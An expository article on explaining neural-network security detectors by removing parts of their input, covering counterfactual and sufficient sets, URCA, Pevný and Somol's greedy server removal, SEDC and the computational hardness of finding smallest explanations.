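# Explaining why a neural network flagged something as malicious by removing parts of its input

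## What does it mean to explain a verdict by removing inputs?

Explanation by removal is a way to find out why a neural network classified something as malicious. One removes part of the input, runs the network again and checks whether the classification changes. The input may be the list of internet domains that a computer contacted in the last few minutes, the properties of a file, or a graph of the programs and files on a machine. If the network classifies a computer as infected based on all its traffic, but as clean without the traffic to two of the domains, then those two domains are, in a sense that needs some care, the reason it was classified as infected.

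The idea started outside security. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed it for advertisers who wanted to keep their ads off objectionable web pages and needed to know why a classifier had blocked a page. One of their explanations lists six words, including "welcome" and "adult". With all six deleted, the classifier no longer labels the page as adult content. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that remove inputs in some way. They traced the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", a way to find a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where one circumstance and the effect are both absent.

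A detector of this kind computes a numerical score from the input. The verdict is malicious if the score is above a threshold and benign otherwise. Neither the score nor the verdict shows which part of the input mattered.

The verdict goes to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives an organisation's security alerts and investigates them. Such teams have little time per alert. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-member SOC of an American supercomputing centre and counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, depending on the period. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. All the alerts came from written rules, so each one carried a category such as "port scan". An analyst who learns from a neural network only that a computer is infected has less information. In *Discriminative models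 for multi-instance problems with tree-structure*, Pevný and Somol (2017) added explanations to a detector of infected computers because, without an explanation, the investigation "has to start from the very beginning".

### Sets that change the verdict and sets that keep it

Martens and Provost define an explanation by three conditions. Write $D$ for the input, $C(D)$ for the verdict on it, and $D \setminus E$ for the input with the set $E$ taken out. Then $E$ explains the verdict if

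1. everything in $E$ occurs in the input,
2. removing $E$ changes the verdict, so that $C(D \setminus E) \neq C(D)$, and
3. removing only a part of $E$ never changes it.

A set that meets conditions 1 and 2 is called a counterfactual set, because the verdict would have been different if these inputs had been absent. Condition 3 makes the set minimal, with no unnecessary members. A minimal set is not always the smallest one, since a set with different members may change the verdict with fewer removals.

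One can also look for parts of the input that are enough to keep the verdict. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for a set $S$ such that the score still reaches the threshold when the detector gets only $S$. This is a sufficient set, and it too can be minimal or smallest. They prefer it to the counterfactual set because a counterfactual set depends heavily on whatever remains in the input. They add that searching for small removals with large effects can turn up quirks of the network that make no sense to a person.

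*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation or "sufficient reason", and the counterpart that changes the verdict a contrastive explanation or "necessary reason". These definitions are broader than removal, since a feature such as packet size may change to any value it could take. A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some new combination of values changes the verdict. With removal, each input has only one alternative, which is to be absent.

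Many explanation methods give each input an importance score instead of returning a set. The score measures the input's influence on the detector's output. Both kinds of explanation come from running the detector on altered inputs. Each run is called a model query, and the computation an explanation requires is usually measured in queries.

### A detector with three domains

A small example shows how these definitions behave. Suppose a detector looks only at whether a computer contacted the domains A, B and C, and computes

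$$\text{score} = 3A + 2B + 1C - 2.5,$$

where each letter is 1 if the computer contacted that domain and 0 if it did not. The verdict is malicious if the score is above 0. A certain computer contacted all three domains, so its score is 3.5 and the detector flags it. Seven model queries cover everything one could remove.

| Domains removed | Domains left | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 3.5 | malicious |
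| A | B, C | 0.5 | malicious |
| B | A, C | 1.5 | malicious |
| C | A, B | 2.5 | malicious |
| A, B | C | −1.5 | benign |
| A, C | B | −0.5 | benign |
| B, C | A | 0.5 | malicious |
| A, B, C | none | −2.5 | benign |

No single removal changes the verdict, so someone who tested the domains one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered, even though the detector looks at nothing else. Removing A and B together changes the verdict, as does removing A and C. These are the two minimal counterfactual sets, and because each has two members, both are also the smallest. Removing all three domains changes the verdict too, but that set is not minimal because removing two of them is enough.

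To find the sufficient sets, we look at which inputs remain in the same table. The verdict stays the same when only A remains or when only B and C remain, but not when B or C remains alone. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {A} and {B, C}, and {A} is the smallest.

So the necessary domains and the sufficient domains are different here. No domain was necessary in the ordinary sense, because the alarm remains when any one of them is removed. {A, B} means that the alarm required at least one of A and B, while {A} means that contact with A would have raised the alarm on an otherwise silent computer. A ranking of the domains by importance, with A first and C last, would show neither fact. Martens and Provost make this complaint about importance scores in general, saying that they show which words have the most influence but not which combination produced the classification.

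Each minimal sufficient set in the example shares a member with each minimal counterfactual set. {A} overlaps with both {A, B} and {A, C}, and so does {B, C}. They must overlap, because if a sufficient set shared no member with some counterfactual set, removing the counterfactual set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the verdict would have to both change and stay the same. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the general result for the broader definitions, in which features can take any value. The minimal sets of one kind are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every set of the other kind, so a complete list of either yields the other.

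For plain removal, the argument can fail when some input counts in the computer's favour. Suppose we add a fourth domain D with weight −1, perhaps the update server of an antivirus program, and the computer contacts all four. The score is now 2.5. Removing A alone lowers it to −0.5, so {A} is a counterfactual set. But B and C by themselves score 0.5, so {B, C} is a sufficient set, and it shares no member with {A}. The contradiction is only apparent, because keeping just B and C also removes D, which had been lowering the score. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a sufficient set to preserve the verdict whatever values the other features take. {B, C} fails that test, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and the relation holds again. "Sufficient" can thus mean enough when everything else is absent, or enough whatever the other features are, and a reader of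 such an explanation should know which one the method tested.

A verdict can also have several correct explanations. For the original detector, {A, B} and {A, C} each meet all three conditions, and nothing in the definition favours one over the other. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) points out that many methods for finding minimal sufficient sets return only one, even when others are equally valid. An analyst who receives {A} and finds that A is a harmless advertising server might close the alert without learning that B and C together were enough to raise it. Carter and colleagues' method reduces this problem by setting aside each sufficient set it finds and searching the remaining inputs for another. Here it would return {A} and then {B, C}. But the sets it returns never overlap, so it can miss a sufficient set that shares a member with one it has already found.

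The definitions so far explain the verdict. One can also explain the score, which changes the answers. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as sufficient if keeping it alone leaves the output within a chosen distance of the original, and necessary if removing it brings the output within that distance of what the model gives with no information. With a distance of 1, and the empty input standing for no information, {A} is no longer sufficient, since it scores 0.5 and the original scores 3.5. {A, B} is sufficient because it scores 2.5. It is also necessary, since removing it leaves a score of −1.5, and the empty input scores −2.5. The definitions based on the verdict fit better when an analyst acts on the alarm itself, but there is a case for explaining the score when a SOC uses scores to decide which alert to open first.

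Removing inputs can explain a malicious verdict but not a clean one. A computer that contacted only B scores −0.5 and passes as clean, and removing B cannot make the verdict malicious. Martens and Provost deliberately set aside the question of why a page was not flagged, because the usual reason is that it contained none of the countless combinations that would have got it flagged. The method also needs a detector that treats an empty input as benign. If the constant in the formula were +1 instead of −2.5, the detector would flag a computer that had contacted nothing, and there would be no counterfactual set to find.

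### Why it fired, whether it was right, and what the attacker did

Removing inputs explains only why a detector fired, which is easy to confuse with whether it was right or what the attacker did. Martens and Provost make a similar distinction between explaining how the model works and explaining how the world works, and they note that the model's reasons help explain the world to the extent that the model matches it. In their example, the model's use of the word "welcome" looked odd until they recalled that adult sites often greet visitors with a page asking them to confirm their age, a real pattern that the model had picked up.

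Security detectors often rely on features unrelated to malicious behavior. A tutorial in the survey *SoK* (2022) trains a detector built from decision trees on CTU-13, a public collection of network records with about 65 million benign entries and 1.5 million from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). Importance scores showed that the detector relied heavily on port numbers and start times. The collection happens to contain only a small range of port numbers tied to virtual machines, and the detector had learned this accidental link between those ports and malicious traffic. An explanation that lists the ports accurately describes why this detector flags traffic. An analyst learns nothing about botnets from it, but the developer can use it to repair the training data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) found features with no bearing on security among the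 strong influences in all four of the security tasks it examined, and *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) still treats reliance on short-lived details such as ports and subnets as a current problem.

Removing inputs cannot show whether the detector was right, because the counterfactual sets depend only on the input and the detector. Two computers that contacted A, B and C get identical explanations, even if one is infected and the other belongs to a researcher who visits such domains for work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites an old result about intrusion detection, that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one computer in a thousand is infected, a detector that catches every infection and wrongly flags 1% of clean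 computers raises about ten false alarms for each true one, and the false alarms come with counterfactual sets as valid as the true one's.

It is also not always clear-cut whether an alert is "right". Yang and colleagues separate false positives, where the system mistakes harmless activity for an attack, from benign triggers, where the alert correctly matches a security event that the organisation has good reason to accept, such as a weak encryption key on a machine about to be retired. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts in the period the researchers classified, and failed attack attempts made up at least another 27%.

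The explanation may leave out what the attacker did. Suppose the malware reached the computer from a domain that the detector gives no weight. Removing that domain changes nothing, so it appears in no minimal set, although it is the domain an investigator would most like to know about. Yang and colleagues describe a similar real incident, in which the alerts came from rules instead of a neural network. In November 2021 an attacker entered a server at the supercomputing centre through a database account that had no password, and downloaded three files. None of this raised an alert. The compromised server then began to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off 1,100 alerts in about three and a half hours. If someone had explained those alerts by removal, the explanation would have consisted of the scans.

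Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted them to understand the security event. The interviewers concluded that existing methods mostly help with checking the model. Ndichu and colleagues are more hopeful about counterfactual explanations, which they consider well suited to a security operations centre (SOC) because they suggest where to look next. That seems fair, though knowing where to look is only part of understanding an attack. At the supercomputing centre, the scans were enough to show an analyst which server to cut off, at 07:11 on the morning of the attack. The forensic work took much longer, and the team did not have a snapshot of the server to examine until 23 December.

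## How did a detector of infected computers name the connections behind its verdict?

The method that Pevný and Somol used to explain their detector of infected computers came from *URCA* (Silveira and Diot, 2010), a tool for network operators. When a monitoring system raises an alarm about a busy link, the operator learns that the traffic in a certain minute was unusual, but not which flows were responsible. (A flow is one network connection or web request, recorded with its properties.) Testing every combination of flows is impractical because $n$ flows have $2^n$ subsets, so *URCA* runs the detector again on parts of the traffic.

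### How URCA narrows an alarm

URCA, short for Unsupervised Root Cause Analysis, needs only one thing from a detector, a score for any set of flows. A patent application for the tool, *Detecting and classifying anomalies in communication networks* on Google Patents, contains the full procedure. URCA takes one property of the flows at a time, such as the destination network, and groups the candidate flows by their value for that property. It removes one group from the full traffic, scores what remains, puts the group back and does the same with the next. It narrows the candidates to a single group if

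- (a) the traffic looks normal without that group, and
- (b) removing any other group instead leaves the alarm in place.

If either condition fails, all the candidates stay and URCA moves on to the next property.

Suppose that computers in many different networks flood one server with traffic, and the detector's score is 9, where anything above 6 is an alarm. URCA first groups the flows by source network. Removing any one group leaves the rest of the flood and a score still above 6, so URCA keeps all the flows. It then groups them by destination network. The score falls to 2 without the flows to the victim's network but stays near 9 without the flows to any other network, so URCA keeps only the flows to the victim's network. It then narrows down the destination address and port in the same way, one binary digit at a time.

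The patent application uses the threshold of 6, but traffic counted as normal only if it scored 3 or below, which left a safety margin. With a limit for normal traffic close to 6, URCA could discard flows that belonged to the anomaly, and with one close to 0, it could keep many that did not. The developers chose 3 after trying several values on a recording in which they had identified the anomalous flows by hand.

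Removal suits the detector in these experiments, which is called ASTUTE and is a statistical test, not a neural network. It measures how much each flow's packet count changed from one time interval to the next and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{\sqrt{V/N}},$$

where $A$ is the average change, $V$ the variance of the changes and $N$ the number of flows. When flows are independent, some grow while others shrink, and the average stays near zero. A flood makes many flows grow together. Taking those flows out brings the average back towards zero, and the alarm stops.

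Silveira and Diot ran URCA on six traffic recordings from GEANT2, a backbone that connects European research networks. URCA needed at most ten rounds, one for each property, and finished within seven for over 98% of the anomalies. They checked the results against real anomalies they had analysed by hand and artificial ones they had injected into the traffic. They report that URCA accurately diagnosed network scans, floods and major routing changes.

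URCA's conditions only work if the flows behind an alarm have something in common. In the earlier example of the detector with the three domains A, B and C, no single removal clears the alarm, so condition (a) fails and URCA would return all three domains. Multi-stage attacks can cause the same problem. *Anomaly Extraction in Backbone Networks Using Association Rules* (Brauckhoff, Dimitropoulos and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the Sasser worm, which first scanned for targets, then connected to a backdoor on port 9996 and finally downloaded a 16-kilobyte program. No single port covers all three stages, so URCA could isolate the worm's traffic only through another property the stages share, such as the network they came from.

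### A detector that judges the whole computer

Pevný and Somol wanted to find infected computers from their web traffic, and they first presented their detector at a workshop in Vienna in October 2016. One could train a detector on individual flows, each labeled as caused by malware or not. They considered such labels almost impossible to get, even from an experienced analyst, because malware makes many of the same requests as people do. For example, they had seen malware contact google.com to check that the internet connection worked. Access to the infected machine does not always help either, because a malicious browser plug-in sends its requests through the browser, which is a legitimate program.

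Pevný and Somol labeled whole computers as infected or clean, which is much easier than labeling each connection. Their model then learned during training which traffic distinguished the infected computers. A group of requests is also better evidence than a single one. One visit to an advertising server means little, but a great many visits may indicate malware that earns money by loading advertisements.

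The input is every web request that one computer made within five minutes. The number of flows can range from dozens to millions, while an ordinary neural network expects an input of fixed length. The solution was to group the requests by server and the servers by computer, and to shrink each group to a fixed size by pooling, which combines any number of vectors into one by taking the mean or the maximum of each entry. The network works in four steps:

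1. It describes each request by 36 simple statistics, such as the length of the address, the frequency of vowels and the server's status code, and turns them into a vector of 40 numbers.
2. It pools the vectors of all requests to the same server, which leaves one vector per server.
3. It transforms the server vectors and pools them, which leaves one vector for the computer.
4. It computes a single output from that vector. A positive output means infected, a negative one clean.

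If $x$ is a request, $s$ a server and $c$ the computer, the whole calculation is

$$\text{output} = f\Big(\operatorname*{pool}_{s \in c}\; \psi\big(\operatorname*{pool}_{x \in s}\; \phi(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $\phi$, $\psi$ and $f$ are the parts of the network that training adjusts. Since pooling accepts any number of items, one can drop a server's requests and run the network again without putting anything in their place.

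None of the 36 statistics comes from the host name, so the network has no information about the domain names that make up the explanations. It responds only to what the requests look like. The analyst can therefore learn from a listed domain where the suspicious-looking requests went, but nothing about the domain's reputation.

The data came from Cognitive Threat Analytics, a Cisco service that processed about ten billion web log entries a day. The training set covered 850 million flows and roughly 20 million computers, 172,013 of them infected, in 500 large networks. The test set, from 7 March 2016, covered 120 million flows and about 3 million computers. The roughly 3,000 infected computers in the test set accounted for about 500,000 flows, or some 170 each. A computer counted as infected in a five-minute window if at least one of its requests was known malware traffic, and as clean otherwise.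 Pevný and Somol admit that this labelling is far from perfect and that quite a lot of infected computers were probably labelled clean.

Pevný and Somol trained six network designs, three with mean pooling and three with maximum pooling. The simpler networks with maximum pooling did very well on the training data but considerably worse on the test data. Pevný and Somol suspect that these networks had memorised specific patterns in the requests of known malware, much like a conventional signature detector. The simple networks with mean pooling were among the best, and the researchers think this is because those networks had learned how infected computers behave in general.

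Pevný and Somol also examined what kinds of traffic the network had learned to recognise. They took the 40 units that process single requests and looked up which requests from infected computers produced the highest values. Some units responded to data hidden in very long web addresses, others to encrypted connections to bare numerical addresses or to subdomains that looked machine-generated. An analyst could label these units once and reuse the labels for later alarms. But this method describes the detector in general, and an analyst handling an alarm needs to know why the detector flagged a particular computer.

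### Removing one server at a time

For a single verdict, Pevný and Somol took from URCA the idea of running the detector without a group of flows. They changed what happens next. URCA puts each group back before it tests another, and their algorithm leaves the most influential group out and continues from there:

1. Run the network on all of the computer's traffic. The output is positive, because the verdict was "infected".
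2. For each server, run the network without the flows to that server.
3. Permanently remove the server whose absence lowers the output most.
4. If the output is still positive, go back to step 2 with the remaining servers. If it is negative, stop.
5. Report the domains of all the removed servers as the reason for the verdict.

This is a greedy search: it takes the best single step each time without looking further ahead. Pevný and Somol chose it because finding the smallest possible set exactly is probably too hard. For the detector with the domains A, B and C, where URCA would make no progress, the search first removes A, which lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.5. It then removes B, which lowers the score to −1.5, and returns {A, B}. This is one of the two smallest counterfactual sets, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee a smallest set in general. It never checks whether a domain it removed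 early is still needed once later ones are gone, so the list may contain an unnecessary domain.

The list also identifies only servers, not individual requests. If a hacked website serves both ordinary pages and malware, the algorithm removes all requests to it together. Pevný and Somol suggest showing the analyst some example requests for each domain, but the search does not determine which of those requests raised the output.

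The method assumes that malware adds its own flows to the user's and does not block any of them. Pevný and Somol call this assumption additivity. If it holds, removing the malware's flows leaves the traffic the computer would have produced without the infection, and the detector should classify the computer as clean.

The assumption that malware only adds traffic is reasonable for malware that shows advertisements, sends spam or contacts its operators, but some malware might also prevent a computor from reaching the update server of its antivirus program. The missing requests would then be part of the evidence, but the search could not identify them because it can only remove requests that happened. Even when malware only adds traffic, the detector may flag an uninfected user with unusual habits, and the search then removes that user's own flows.

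The change of verdict at the end does not confirm the assumption either. If the detector treats a computer with no traffic as clean, removing servers one by one must eventually bring the output below zero, whatever caused the alarm. A short list does show that the alarm depended on only a few servers, but a harmless podcast app could also produce a short list.

### The one published example

Pevný and Somol printed the explanation of a single incident, which lists four domains, each with a value of the network's output: 4.84 for inkstuds.org, 2.07 for feeds.podtrac.com, 0.21 for youtube-nocookie.com and 0.18 for upload.wikimedia.org. According to the description, the values show how the output falls as the search removes the domains.

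Each value must be the output before the domain next to it was removed. This is an inference, because the paper does not state it. The search stops only when the output is negative, so if the values were from after each removal, it would have stopped too early, with the output still positive at 0.18. On this reading, the incident went as follows.

| Domain removed | Output before | Output after | Decrease |
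|---|---|---|---|
| inkstuds.org | 4.84 | 2.07 | 2.77 |
| feeds.podtrac.com | 2.07 | 0.21 | 1.86 |
| youtube-nocookie.com | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| upload.wikimedia.org | 0.18 | below 0 | more than 0.18 |

The first two domains account for about 96% of the original output. The other two are on the list only because the remaining output, 0.21, was still slightly above the threshold. If the operators had set the threshold at 0.5 to get fewer false alarms, the same search on the same computer would have returned only inkstuds.org and feeds.podtrac.com. An analyst couldn't tell this from the four names alone, so it helps that Pevný and Somol also print the outputs.

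The last two rows show an odd pattern. In the third round the search chose youtube-nocookie.com, which lowered the output by only 0.03, so removing upload.wikimedia.org at that point would have lowered it by 0.03 at most. One round later, removing upload.wikimedia.org lowered the output by more than 0.18. Evidently either domain was enough to keep the output up, and it dropped substantially only when both were gone. The network's maximum pooling can produce this pattern. If two servers have nearly the same highest value in some entry, removing one changes little because the other's value is used instead. Once the first two domains were gone, neither of the last two removals was superfluous, because making only one of them would have left the output at about 0.18 or more.

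### Was the explanation right?

Pevný and Somol looked up the four domains in VirusTotal, a service that collects information about malicious files and web addresses, and found that malware samples had communicated with the last three. For the first, they found a post on a Tumblr blog, also named Inkstuds, which reported that attackers had hacked the site and used it to spread malware.

The post is the better evidence. The network had no access to the name inkstuds.org, but the site that contributed most to its output had been hacked. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the output were unrelated to malware, but it does not prove that this computer was infected there. The address on the list is a podcast feed, and the second domain appears to be one too, so an app checking for new episodes could have made both requests.

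The VirusTotal result is much weaker evidence. The domain youtube-nocookie.com serves embedded YouTube videos, and upload.wikimedia.org serves the images on Wikipedia. Malware contacts popular services for many reasons, as Pevný and Somol had observed with google.com, so almost any widely used domain would probably pass a test of whether some malware sample had communicated with it. To make the test informative, one would also have to look up the domains that the computer contacted but the search did not remove, and check whether fewer of them passed.

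The example also comes from the simplest network with maximum pooling, one of the networks that did considerably worse on new data than in training. It isn't known how Pevný and Somol picked this incident or what the explanations for the other infected computers looked like. They write that the greedy search works "surprisingly well", but they don't report how often it finds the right domains.

Such a figure is hard to get for network traffic. Brauckhoff and colleagues, who extracted the flows behind alarms on a backbone network, found it very hard to establish which flows an event had caused. They still worked through 31 anomalies and reported that their method found the anomalous flows in every case, with between 2 and 8.5 false positives on average. Their method takes the flows that several detectors flag as suspicious and looks for combinations of properties that many of those flows share,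 without rerunning a detector.

Pevný and Somol were in a better position than most to measure the accuracy of their explanations, because they counted a computer as infected only if Cisco's system had recognised at least one of its requests as malware traffic. For each of the roughly 3,000 infected computers in the test set, they could have checked whether the explanation included the server that received that request. The test would have been imperfect, because malware may also make requests that Cisco did not recognise, and the network may have relied on those, but it would have covered thousands of explanations instead of one.

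### A later test with known answers

In *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data*, Pevný, Lisý and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem using data for which they knew the correct explanation. They worked with the same family of networks, extended to any records in which lists contain further lists, such as a scan of the devices on a local network. They generated artificial records that resembled real ones, planted a pattern in some of them, such as a certain manufacturer together with a certain model name, and trained the network to recognise the records with the pattern. A good explanation would contain the planted values and little else.

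They looked for a small sufficient set, one that keeps the verdict on its own, not a counterfactual set. The search first chooses which large branches of a record to keep, then prunes within them. For web traffic, this would mean choosing the servers first and then the individual requests, a step that the earlier algorithm lacks. Across 420 artificial data sets, a greedy search of this kind included an average of 0.23 values that were not part of the planted pattern. A second pass, which tried removing each chosen value, reduced this to 0.09. A tuned version of GNNExplainer, a well-known method for explaining networks that work on graphs, included 2.39.

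These numbers are much better evidence than a single incident, but they count only superfluous values, not missing ones. Pevný and colleagues also point out that real data are messier, because the classes overlap and a verdict may have several good explanations. They tested sufficient sets, so the results do not show how accurate the lists of removed domains were.

Pevný and colleagues then trained a network to tell malware from clean programs using real reports from Cuckoo Sandbox, which runs a program in isolation and records what it does. The reports whose verdicts they explained had about 99,000 entries on average, but the explanations usually consisted of just one. A typical one was the sandbox machine's start time, 18:41:34 on 18 July 2019. The malware and the clean programs came from different periods, and the network had learned to tell them apart by date. After the researchers normalised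 all the time fields and retrained the network, the explanations made sense.

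## How is a smallest set of responsible inputs found, and how long does it take?

Pevný and Somol removed servers greedily because they suspected that finding the smallest set exactly would be too hard. No known method quickly finds a smallest counterfactual set for every neural network and every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Searches that don't guarantee a smallest set often finish in under a second. The sets they return are usually small, but some contain inputs that did not need to be removed.

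### Why the exact problem is hard

Suppose a detector has a list of domain pairs and flags any computer that contacted both members of a pair. The list contains six pairs:

A–B, A–C, A–D, B–E, C–F, D–G.

A computer contacted all seven domains. Clearing the alarm requires breaking all six pairs by removing at least one domain from each. Removing A breaks three pairs but leaves B–E, C–F and D–G. No two of these pairs share a domain, so breaking them takes three more removals, for a total of four. Removing B, C and D instead breaks all six pairs with three removals.

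A small neural network can compute this rule with one hidden unit per pair. The unit for domains $u$ and $v$ has the value $\max(0, x_u + x_v - 1)$, where $x_u$ is 1 if the computer contacted $u$ and 0 otherwise. This value is 1 if the computer contacted both domains and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the units and subtracts 0.5, so the score is positive whenever the computer contacted both domains in at least one pair.

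If we draw the domains as points and the pairs as lines between them, the task is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line, called a smallest vertex cover. The construction works for any list of pairs, so a fast method for finding smallest counterfactual sets in neural networks would also find smallest vertex covers fast. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Vertex cover is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked fast.

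*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) contains a similar proof. It starts from an input in which everything is absent and concerns finding the fewest inputs that must be added to change the verdict, whereas the example above starts with everything present and removes inputs. The paper's general problem lets each input change in either direction, and a result about it need not hold for removal alone. In the example, the computer contacted every domain on the list, so inputs can only be removed and the hardness applies to removal too.

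They compared neural networks with two simpler kinds of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs alter the verdict? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is a given set sufficient, whatever the other inputs are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there such a sufficient set with at most $k$ inputs? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

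For a neural network, even checking that a set is sufficient is hard under this definition, because one has to show that no combination of values for the other inputs changes the output. Finding a small sufficient set is harder still. The entry $\Sigma_2^p$-complete means that it would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves the same for networks with continuous inputs.

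That paper also defines a version closer to removal, in which every input outside the set takes one fixed value. Checking a set then takes a single model query, which lowers the complexity of finding a small one to NP, though the problem is still NP-complete. If a detector fires only when at least one domain from every listed pair is present, its smallest sufficient set is again a smallest vertex cover.

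*Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) both study sets of features whose values can be changed in some way that alters the classification. Removing a set of features changes their values in only one way, so a hardness proof for the papers' definition does not automatically apply to removal.

All these results concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation of their approach. A particular alarm may be much easier to explain. Vertex cover is manageable when the answer is small, because one method solves it in time about $2^k$ times the size of the graph, where $k$ is the number of removals. With four removals, the factor is only 16. Deep networks may not allow such a shortcut. Barceló and colleagues show that changing the verdict with few changes to the input is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, for networks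 whose weights have few digits and under an unproven assumption about complexity classes.

### Counting the queries

The simplest exact method removes every input on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, stopping when the verdict changes, so the set it finds is a smallest one. Suppose a computer contacted 200 servers and the smallest counterfactual set has four members. There are 200 single servers, 19,900 pairs, 1,313,400 groups of three and 64,684,950 groups of four. If a query takes a thousandth of a second, ruling out every set of three or fewer takes 22 minutes, and finding a set of four takes up to 18 more hours.

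Martens and Provost put the number of groups of $k$ words out of $m$ at $m!/(m-k)!$, but this formula counts each group once for every order in which its members could be picked. The correct number is smaller by a factor of $k!$, which is 24 for groups of four. It still grows far too fast for long texts, and Martens and Provost consider exhaustive search practical only for very short ones, such as search queries and tweets.

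A greedy search is much cheaper. With $n$ servers it makes $n$ queries in the first round, $n-1$ in the second and so on, which for $k$ removals adds up to

$$n + (n-1) + \dots + (n-k+1) = kn - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

For 200 servers and four removals, this takes 794 queries and less than a second. But a SOC that explained 134,000 alerts a day, the highest daily count at the supercomputing centre, would need about 30 hours of computing per day. It could run each round's queries in parallel, since they do not depend on each other, or explain only the alerts that an analyst opens.

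There is also an exact method that can avoid most of the exhaustive search. It uses the fact that every counterfactual set overlaps with every sufficient set, provided that no input counts in the computer's favour. One collects sufficient sets and looks for the smallest set that overlaps with all of them. Take the earlier detector with the domains A, B and C:

1. The search finds the sufficient set {A}. The smallest set that overlaps with it is {A} itself, but removing A leaves a score of 0.5, so the alarm stays on.
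2. The remaining domains must therefore contain another sufficient set, which is {B, C}.
3. {A, B} is one of the smallest sets that overlap with both {A} and {B, C}. Removing A and B changes the verdict, so the search stops.

No smaller set can work, because it would miss either {A} or {B, C}. Finding the smallest overlapping set is itself NP-hard, but it does not require running the detector. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation software can handle this step in practice, and that finding a smallest sufficient set from contrastive sets is often more efficient than searching for it directly. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set, so a feature that appears in no minimal set of one kind can be ignored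 when looking for the other. Both results apply to the broader definitions, in which features can take any value.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* used an exact method to list every minimal sufficient and contrastive explanation for each case in six public data sets. The models were made of many small decision trees, and listing the explanations took between 0.1 and 17 seconds per case on average, depending on the data set. The contrastive explanations were small, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features, and usually smaller than the sufficient ones. But the method relied on a logical description of the whole model, which is much easier to reason about for shallow trees than for a large neural network.

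### Best-first search

Martens and Provost call their own algorithm SEDC, short for Search for Explanations for Document Classification. It resembles a greedy search but keeps the alternatives it passes over:

1. Remove each word on its own and record the score. If the verdict changes, the word is an explanation.
2. Among the combinations that left the verdict unchanged, pick the one with the lowest score that the search has not yet extended.
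3. Extend it by each of the other words in turn, and discard any new combination that contains an explanation already found.
4. Test the rest, record any explanations and return to step 2, for up to 30 rounds.

Step 3 is called pruning. If removing "hate" and "furious" changes the verdict, SEDC doesn't need to test removing "hate", "furious" and "never" together. Because SEDC continues after its first success, it can return several explanations. For the detector with the domains A, B and C, it finds both {A, B} and {A, C}, whereas a greedy search stops at {A, B}.

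For a linear model, the first explanation that SEDC finds is always a smallest one. The score of such a model is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

so removing word $j$ lowers the score by $\beta_j x_j$, whatever else is missing. SEDC removes the words in order of this contribution, starting with the largest. Suppose it needs $k$ words. Then removing the top $k-1$ was not enough. Any other $k-1$ words contribute at most as much in total, so removing them is not enough either, and no explanation can have fewer than $k$ words. The same holds if the model converts its score into a probability with a function that preserves the order of the scores. The proof fails for nonlinear models, including neural networks with hidden layers, because there the effect of a removal depends on what else is gone.

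Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Half of the pages had adult content. They trained one linear and one nonlinear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. Each explanation could have up to 30 words.

| | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest explanation | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
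| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

SEDC took longer on the nonlinear model because it runs the model repeatedly, and each run took much longer. Martens and Provost found that the search did not backtrack more. The total time therefore depends on how long each query takes as well as on the number of queries.

Most pages without an explanation contained too much evidence for adult content, and one required about 40 removals. A detector of infected computers could have the same problem with malware that contacts hundreds of similar servers, because removing only a few of them would not turn off the alarm. Martens and Provost suggest showing the best partial explanation in such cases. *URCA* might do better, since it removes all flows with a common property at once.

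With the linear model, SEDC explained 90% of the pages wrongly classified as adult, using 9.2 words on average, and 76% of the pages correctly classified as adult, using 15.3 words. These false alarms probably scored closer to the threshold, so SEDC had to remove fewer words to cross it. If the same holds for security detectors, a short explanation would be a weak sign that the alarm is false.

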